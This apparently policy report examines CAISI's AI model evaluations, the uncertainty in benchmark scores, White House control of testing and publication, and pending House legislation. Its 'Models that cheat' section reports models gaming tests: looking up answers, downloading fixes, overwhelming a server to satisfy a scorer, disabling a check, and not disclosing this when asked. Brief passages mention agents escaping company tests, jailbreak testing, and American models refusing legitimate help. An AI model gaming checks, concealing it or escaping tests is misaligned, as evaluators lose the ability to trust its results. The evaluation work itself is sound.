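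p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The center then converts ability into points, so that 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

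This method makes it easy to combine many tests, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them. V4 Pro does not fit that assumption very well. It matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but scored 14 points lower on hacking challenges. The center weighted five subjects equally, and different weights could easily have made the lag longer or shorter. "Eight months behind" is a useful summary for members of Congress, but they should not apply it to any one ability.

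The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the most detailed of the later reports. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The table shows some of its scores and those of other models, as percentages, from this assessment and the V4 Pro evaluation. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models. A dash means that neither report gives a score.

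| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack known flaws in Chrome's V8 | 21 | – | – | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve 285 hacking challenges | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 42 | 44 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 489 real software problems | 75 | 74 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
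| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

GLM-5.2 was only 4 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, but 18 points behind on PortBench, a software test the center built and keeps private. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 may have seen the public problems, or many like them, in training. The difference could also arise because PortBench requires translating a whole program, which is a different skill from fixing a bug. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with gaps of 5 and 16 points.

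The center used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. The center also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, the center wrote 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without any stated bad purpose. A refusal rate therefore depends a good deal on how openly the user states a malicious purpose. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a marked improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. The center cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards entirely.

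Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and the center tested it with the UK AI Security Institute before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on about 20.

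The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that K3 can sometimes complete an attack on a small, badly protected network once it has initial access, but it is much weaker evidence about a well-defended one.

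### Models that cheat

All these scores assume that a model solved the tasks in the way the testers intended. In late 2025 the center checked that assumption by building an AI tool to search its old test records, and people then reviewed the cases it found. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for the center, count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test actually works, even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not understand that it was doing anything wrong.

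Some models looked up answers instead of solving the problems. Cybench uses challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post their solutions online. CAISI reported three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a challenge's secret string and submitted it, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix.

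Others satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. In one test, GPT-4o had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it sent the server a continuous stream of random data until the server was overwhelmed. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o passed. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it only disabled the check.

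Successful cheating was rare on most tests. It accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but at least 4.8% on the center's version of CVE-Bench, which includes the server task. If none of those attempts would have succeeded without cheating, cheating raised the average CVE-Bench score by almost five percentage points. It could also have changed the models' ranking, since only some of them found the loopholes.

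The only models that the center caught cheating on Cybench were American. If the center used the same runs to compare GPT-5 with DeepSeek, cheating raised GPT-5's score slightly, but three cases would explain very little of the 33-point gap.

The models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none guessed correctly. More capable models may well succeed more often. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK institute had found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, including GPT-5.6 and Mythos Preview. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, so evaluators have to check what a model did rather than rely on its answers.

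In response, the center now runs coding tests without internet access. For hacking tests, it lets models install software and visit approved websites, because a real attacker would have tools and reference material. It also rewrote its instructions, some of which had been unclear. In the CVE-Bench prompt, it now tells models that they must use the specified flaw and will fail if they overwhelm the server by other means.

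CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* discusses the compromise these changes involve. Tight restrictions prevent cheating but can hide what a model would do in the real world, where nobody would stop it from searching the web. In a test of how dangerous a model is, a high score that it got by finding a published attack may still be relevant, since a criminal could do the same, but the score isn't evidence that the model can work out an attack on its own.

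The center has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, a sensible addition after agents escaped from company tests in July.

### How much a score can show

Even an honest score depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger set and the model attempts each one once, the standard error is

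√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from roughly 46% to 74%. The model might therefore solve fewer than half of such tasks or almost three-quarters of them.

More tasks help, but slowly. An evaluator would need about 1,000 of them to get the interval down to 3 points on each side.

Running the same 50 tasks again may not help at all. The usual formula for several runs is

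standard error = √((b + w/m)/n),

where *b* is the variance between tasks, *w* is the variance from one run to the next on the same task, and *m* is the number of runs. If the model always solves the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 20, then *w* is zero and ten runs leave the standard error at 7 points. If it has a 60% chance on every task, then *b* is zero and ten runs reduce the standard error to about 2 points. Real models are somewhere in between.

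This is why NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on all similar questions. The model that always solves the same 30 tasks has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 7 points either way. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on the wider range of tasks.

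Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This method often gives narrower intervals than a simple average, but it relies on more assumptions, which evaluators need to check.

The center's reports show why the distinction matters. GLM-5.2's score of 39.3% on 285 hacking challenges has a standard error of 2.9 points, which matches the simple formula. Its score of 21.4% on ExploitBench has a standard error of only 0.9 points, although the test covers just 41 flaws. The formula gives about that error for 1,968 independent trials, which is the number of flags in three runs of the test (41 flaws × 16 flags × 3 runs). The center may have calculated it that way. But the flags for one flaw are not independent, since a model that cannot crash V8 will not get to run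 code in it. The uncertainty about how GLM-5.2 would do on other flaws is therefore probably much larger.

GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark in the center's joint report with the UK institute, released six days after that assessment. The difference could be due to chance, a change in setup or both.

Comparing two models is harder still. If the first model solves 30 of the 50 tasks and the second solves 35, the second leads by 10 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 9.5 points when the two results are independent. Comparing the models task by task can reduce the error. If the second model solved six tasks that the first missed and failed one that the first solved, the standard error falls to about 5 points. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, but it comes from only the seven tasks where the models' results differed.

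In the center's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, K2 scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. The center's version of the test had only 15 tasks when the center studied cheating, so the 13.8-point gap amounts to about two tasks. The center was probably right to call K2 only a modest improvement overall.

If a model solved 30 of 50 test tasks, a witness could accurately tell the Science Committee that it would probably solve about half to three-quarters of similar tasks under the same conditions. The result would not justify saying that the model was better than one that had solved 27, or that it was safe because it had failed 20, since a failure may only mean that the model needed a better prompt or a larger budget.

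A score of zero also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. As a rule of thumb, when a model fails all *n* tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of 41 flaws, so its true rate could be as high as about 7%, which could matter a great deal to someone with hundreds of flaws to try.

Standards that rely on a cutoff score have the same problem. Suppose a standard treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60% of 50 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 50% would reach the cutoff by luck about one time in ten, and a model whose true rate is slightly above 60% would often miss it. A standard could set the cutoff with a margin for error or require many more tasks.

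It is easier to standardize how evaluators run and report a test. NIST published a draft on this, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. It applies only to tests that a computer scores automatically. The center acknowledged in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot serve every purpose.

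### What voluntary testing leaves out

Developers decide which models to offer the center and when, so a company that expected a bad result could delay the test until after release or not ask for one. The center's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to judge without knowing how many models the companies could have offered. Some developers may also have no agreement with the center. Meta, for example, was not among the five that had one in May.

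Internal use is another gap. A company may use a new model for months to write software or do research before releasing it, and may never release it. The model can still cause harm during that time if it behaves badly or someone steals it. The center has tested some unreleased models, but a voluntary agreement does not let it require access to the rest.

Developers can also ignore the center's findings. Transformer pointed out that neither the companies nor the federal government is legally required to act on them. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the larger UK institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found less, or it may have shared its findings privately. Outsiders cannot tell which, so it is difficult for Congress to judge how useful the tests are.

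Even a thorough test may soon be out of date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, less than a month after the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new version uses the same base model, and all the improvement came from further training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of the ability to build attacks. Z.ai gave the new version its own name, so the center knew there was something new to test, and it has since published on GLM-5.3 as well. But a developer may change a closed model's safeguards or give it new tools without renaming it.

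The agreements allow testing after release, but the center would have to know that something had changed and have staff free to retest the model. It would also need better methods for monitoring models in ordinary use. NIST (2026) reviewed monitoring methods in AI 800-4, drawing on three workshops and the research literature, and found repeated calls for more guidance on studying models in the field and tracking incidents.

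## Who controls the testing and the publication of results

In 2026, much of the authority over testing and publication moved to the White House and the security agencies. The center's staff can design a careful test and still have little say over whether anyone outside government reads the result. Meanwhile, the center lost two directors and then had no permanent one.

### Three directors since April

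In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ mainly on whether he had started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still in onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An Associated Press story on ABC News said the government hired Burns and then fired him. Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote that Burns lasted four days, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

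The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". That explanation is plausible, though the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time. If the explanation is right, money will not solve the center's recruiting problem, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies.

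Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned from the center in July after about three months. In his letter, Khanna first calls the departure a resignation and later an ouster by the White House. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, also became the center's acting director, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

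The White House may have gained a share of the center's management as early as April. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the center that month. The claim came from a senior Commerce official while a White House official was complaining about coordination with Commerce, so it may have been partly a defense of the department. If Kratsios accepted, he was helping to run the center when he told the Science Committee in July that the center could use more resources. In that case, members also had good reason to ask him about its publications.

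### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models early. Models above a certain level of hacking ability would count as "covered frontier models".

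| Office | Main tasks | Role in the NSA director's determination |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; help lead work on the tests and framework | None listed |
| NSA | Help lead work on the tests and framework; advise on the clearinghouse | The director decides |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Protect civilian federal networks; help lead work on the tests and framework; advise on the clearinghouse | The director gives advice |
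| Commerce Department, through NIST | Give advice on the tests and framework | None listed |

The order does not mention the center, although the center was already testing unreleased models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work the center already did. There is a decent argument for using the NSA, because its staff know far more about real attacks than NIST's do. But the new tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered.

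Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no minimum length for this access. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

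The review period comes before the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might still be too short to find some risks, and that major developers might not take part. It also noted that the order relied on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

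In the order, Trump told the agencies to set the threshold for covered models and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then wrote that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director. This ambiguous phrase could mean deciding where the threshold lies, whether a particular model crosses it, or when to share an assessment.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu took the order's wording to cover both the threshold and the individual models. Liu objected that the same official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought the wording gave the NSA director power over sharing. It seems most likely to refer to the threshold, since the order uses "determine" for the threshold just before. But if Budd is right,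 the NSA director also controls what outside researchers learn from the tests.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but the government kept the powers it already had under other laws. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to five senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI had meanwhile limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

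Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the export controls on Anthropic as effectively a licensing regime. That seems fair for those 18 days. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review would surely have noticed that the same government could shut down its product.

Axios also reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two worked closely together. By late June, Commerce had only an advisory role in the new review, although it had used the strongest legal power. The officials in charge of the review reportedly disagreed about who should lead.

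### The halt in publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of them, according to Gizmodo. The officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models internally and work with other agencies.

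In July the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and the joint report on Kimi K3, and it has since published on GLM-5.3. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it was still reporting in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". The July reports came out before the order's August 1 deadline, when the stated reason for the pause still applied. They contained hacking scores, and the GLM-5.2 assessment included some for American models, including Mythos Preview.

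The center had already stopped issuing public reports on American models before the pause, and its last ones came out in 2024. Officials may have allowed exceptions for Chinese models or quietly relaxed the pause. The July reports would also fit a system in which somebody outside the center approves each publication, but the administration has not described one. The clearest loss is probably the center's freedom to decide for itself, including whether to resume public reports on American models.

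Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to research this and publish "as appropriate". The center's 2025 report on DeepSeek included such findings, but the GLM-5.2 assessment did not.

The June pause does not explain this omission, because the center had already left such findings out of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1. The center may have stopped running the tests, perhaps to concentrate on hacking, or it may have run them and withheld the results. Khanna wrote of a "refusal to publish", which assumes there were results. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, which is a better question because the answer would show which explanation is right.

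### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House announced this on August 3 but did not release the document, explain how it would measure models or give a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

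Groups that often disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to it within a week in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. On September 9, a coalition praised the administration's work on AI but asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House had not published it as of the next day, according to CBS News (2026).

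Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records from Cairncross's office under the Freedom of Information Act. The office received the request on August 7. Ten days later, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records.

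Protect Democracy sued Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, Commerce and the Treasury on September 1. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. Its motion (Protect Democracy, 2026) also covers records on GOLD EAGLE, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

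The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful content blacked out. The pages showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but little else. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

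Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order does not give it that power, because developers can decline to take part. But after what happened to Anthropic in June, the group has reason to ask how voluntary the framework is in practice, and the document itself would help answer that.

In October, Liu wrote that there was still no public definition of a covered model and that the government had set no criteria for trusted partners. The White House does not appear to have released the framework since then.

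### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 Reuters relayed another report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Trump had just made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI.

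The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and it did not name the office. This may be the same arrangement or a looser version of it, and neither report establishes whether the three officials moved.

Some critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think being closer to Trump could make the center more prominent and perhaps increase its budget, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

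The argument about money is fairly weak, because Congress provides the money and the administration had requested an increase for the center in its 2027 budget, months before these reports. The argument about influence is better, because the order gave the center no role in deciding which models are covered, and the center's findings are of little use if they never reach the people who make those decisions.

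Neither news report describes the White House changing a finding. The critics are worried because, earlier in the year, the government removed a director within days, deleted the announcement of the center's agreements and paused its reports. A tester who saw this might soften a conclusion without being asked.

The center has little legal independence to lose, although the Associated Press called it an "independent division" of Commerce. It is part of NIST, Congress has not written it into law, and Lutnick already answers to the president. The informality of the arrangement is more worrying. Raman remains formally responsible for the center, so if staff take instructions from someone else, Congress may not know whom to question about a report that was changed or never published.

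The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. His administration also had not explained how it would monitor the safety commitments that AI companies made in September.

### Four letters from Congress

Budd (2026) was the first of these members to write. He sent his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

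The Office of Sen. Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) made the request in Budd's letter sound firmer than it was, because the letter left officials to decide what was possible. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out a few weeks later. The letter may have helped prompt its release, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

On August 4, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, sent nine questions to six senior officials. They mainly asked what standards the government uses to restrict a model, which laws it relies on, what each agency does, and how a company can challenge a decision. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They did not raise the halt in publishing. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex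 if necessary.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. As evidence, they cited one Chinese developer's share price, which roughly doubled after Commerce acted against Anthropic, although share prices can rise for many reasons. They also pointed out that the company OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. Those refusals are a real problem, but they concern how developers train their safeguards at least as much as how the government reviews models. The senators suggested that the government's secrecy was making developers overcautious, which is possible but harder to show.

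Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked about propaganda tests and the reasons for the directors' departures, the deleted documents and the blocked reports. He also asked how the department would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director. He requested answers by September 1.

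Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on October 13, the day after the news about the center's officials. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked that the center get enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department's laboratories and other federal facilities to be able to test models independently, and qualified outside testers to add to that work.

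It is unclear whether the administration answered any of the four letters. The five senators had asked about its "public process", and the framework was still secret when their 30-day deadline passed in early September. A lack of response would not be unusual, since Commerce had gone nearly two years without formally replying to Lofgren's requests.

The letters went to seven officials, but none was addressed to Raman, who had been acting director since July. The members seem to have concluded that he did not make the important decisions.

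### Which findings need to stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest when publishing a finding would save attackers work. Examples are a working attack on an unfixed software flaw, the exact wording of a jailbreak that still succeeds, or a correction to a dangerous laboratory procedure. The NSA also has good reason to keep its test tasks secret, since they may reveal its methods and developers could train models on them.

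A criminal who reads Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench learns that the model is good at hacking, but does not get the model or any of its attacks, which would be much more useful. Officials were right to worry about what Mythos could do, but that worry is a better reason to control access to the model than to withhold a summary of the test.

Publishing scores can still do some harm. A thief could use them to see which unreleased model is most worth stealing, and a criminal could use a comparison of safeguards to choose which chatbot to try first. If the government finds a weakness in a closed model, it could tell the developer, allow time for a fix and then publish. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software, often allowing about 90 days. Delay achieves less with an open-weight model, because attackers can test it themselves, while businesses deciding whether to use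 it need the warning early.

Findings that are harmless on their own can also become sensitive when combined. For example, an attacker might use scores at several computing budgets to estimate how much a successful attack would cost. That is a good reason to have someone with security training read a report before publication, and the center could arrange such a review without a general pause.

Companies have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. Trump's order provides for nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report may decline a voluntary test. The risk of losing participants is a serious argument for secrecy, but officials should make it separately from the national security argument. The limited evidence is reassuring, since Anthropic and OpenAI still had agreements in 2026, after the old institute had published tests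 of their models.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The uncertainty the center reported for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score looks too small, and outsiders can notice this only because the center published its numbers. They cannot check the NSA's classified tests this way. Liu suggests letting federally funded research centers with security clearances assess those tests, which would take time but would let someone other than the NSA find errors.

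Much of what the government has withheld should not be sensitive. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which official makes a decision, how a company can appeal it, or how often a Chinese model repeats propaganda. The White House could publish the framework's procedures and put the threshold and test tasks in a classified annex, much as the five senators proposed for their answer.

The center could also report, without naming models or developers, how many of the models it tested before release had serious weaknesses and how many of those weaknesses the developers fixed. Congress would learn more from those two numbers than from the total number of evaluations, which the center announced in May.

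## From testimony to legislation

Members of Congress can complain about the center by letter, but only a law can give it duties that a commerce secretary cannot change. The Science Committee has approved two bills to do this. The first expired at the end of the last Congress, and the second will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks.

### The first attempt

Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the bipartisan House task force on AI, which published its recommendations in December 2024. MeriTalk describes Obernolte's later plan to write the center into law as building on those recommendations.

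The task force's chairs, Obernolte and Lieu, had already sponsored H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a center at NIST to study how robust, resilient and safe AI systems are. The Science Committee approved the bill on September 11, 2024, three months before the task force endorsed the idea in its bipartisan report.

The committee approved H.R. 9497 and eight other AI bills at a markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full House. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript, in which Lucas, then the chair, assured members that none of the nine would impose regulations. A markup like this mostly confirms agreements that staff have already negotiated. Lofgren reminded members that the two parties had agreed on every bill and amendment, and asked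 for short speeches.

H.R. 9497 expired in January 2025 without becoming law, but much of the package returned in later bills. Of the ten AI bills that the committee approved in June 2026, four have the same names as bills from 2024, apart from the year, and two others, on the center and on documenting AI models, closely resemble earlier bills.

### From a question to a clause

Bill Foster's amendment on standards for AI agents had the most direct link to a hearing. He raised the subject with Kratsios in January and offered the amendment to the center's bill five months later. The committee adopted it by voice vote. Kratsios's friendly answer probably helped, since it suggested that the White House would not object.

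McBride already had a bill on model documentation when she raised the subject at the same hearing, so she was looking for support rather than an idea. She made a comparison with nutrition labels that Lucas had used in 2024 to describe an earlier bill on the same subject.

Obernolte never got a clear answer from Kratsios on making the center permanent, but he still wrote the bill. None of the committee's ten bills from June includes Matheny's 2023 proposal that companies report very large training runs, partly because a reporting requirement would fall largely under the Energy and Commerce Committee's jurisdiction.

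### What H.R. 9363 would require

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18 with Foushee, Babin and two other Republicans. The committee, whose chair is a sponsor, voted a week later. At the markup, members worked from a "substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill. The description here follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), before members amended it.

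The bill would add a section to the 2020 Act giving the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and three months to appoint a director. The name replaces "Standards" with "Security" and keeps the initials CAISI, although the drafters left the old name in the table of contents. The administration has since renamed the center, so this would be its fourth name.

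The director's main duties would be to:

- evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks, hidden instructions, tampering and the copying of a model;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators for classified or unclassified tests of national and economic security risks;
- evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards for testing, security and reliability;
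- find out whether companies are adopting those standards, and what stops them;
- compare American and adversary progress in AI.

Most of this matches the duties Lutnick gave the center in 2025, but his instruction to resist foreign regulation is gone. The check on adoption is new. It is useful because the case for voluntary standards depends on companies following them.

The director would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems the law covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The government already has a category of "covered" models under Executive Order 14409, but it has not released the definition. If Congress passed the bill, there could be a second, public definition that might not match the first.

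One clause relates to the center's loss of influence this year. It would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office. President Trump signed the order, which does not mention the center, 16 days before Obernolte introduced the bill, but it is unclear whether the clause was a response to the order. Including the director would make the center harder to ignore, but would not give the director a vote on which models count as covered.

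The bill would do less for the director's independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no Senate confirmation or fixed term. A future administration could therefore replace a director within days, as this one did with Collin Burns. The center would also be temporary, because the section expires five years after it becomes law.

### What stays voluntary

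H.R. 9363 would not authorize the center to write or enforce rules. A developer could refuse a test and ignore any result or standard.

Publication would also be optional, since the director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign systems. This at least makes clear who decides, which would have helped in June, when White House officials told the center to pause its reports. But the director would still work for the commerce secretary and could be told not to publish.

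Reports would have to go through the same internal review as other NIST publications, as far as the director finds practical. That review does not bring in the outside critics the committee's leaders wanted in December 2023, when they criticized AI safety researchers for reviewing one another's work.

Information that a company gives the center would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

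Under the substitute, if a developer gave the center records showing that its model had leaked customers' files, a state regulator could not use those records against the developer. Supporters argue that companies will disclose more if their disclosures cannot hurt them. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots report their own mistakes to NASA and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. But that protection has exceptions for accidents and crimes, which the substitute lacks. The aviation regulator also has many other ways to find out what happened, and AI has no comparable regulator.

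The clause also leaves unclear whether a state could act on the same facts if it learned them from a whistleblower, and whether a test score counts as information that the company provided. If a score does count, the center would need a developer's permission to publish a report on a closed American model but could publish freely on a Chinese open-weight model. That would write into law the center's present tendency to publish mostly on Chinese models.

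### Fifteen experts and some foreign partners

The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's statutory salary, a little under $300,000.

Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $4.5 million a year in basic pay, less than a quarter of the $20 million that the bill would authorize. The cap on the number of these experts would therefore limit hiring well before the money ran out. The maximum salary is generous for a government job but probably would not close the gap with industry that Kratsios described in July.

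The director could work, share information and exchange staff with similar centers in other countries, except foreign adversaries. The bill uses the list of adversaries in defense law, which names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The center already works with the UK institute, most visibly on Kimi K3, so the clause would mainly protect that work from a secretary who disliked it. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, describes the authority as also covering standards work with international organizations, which is broader than the clause in the substitute.

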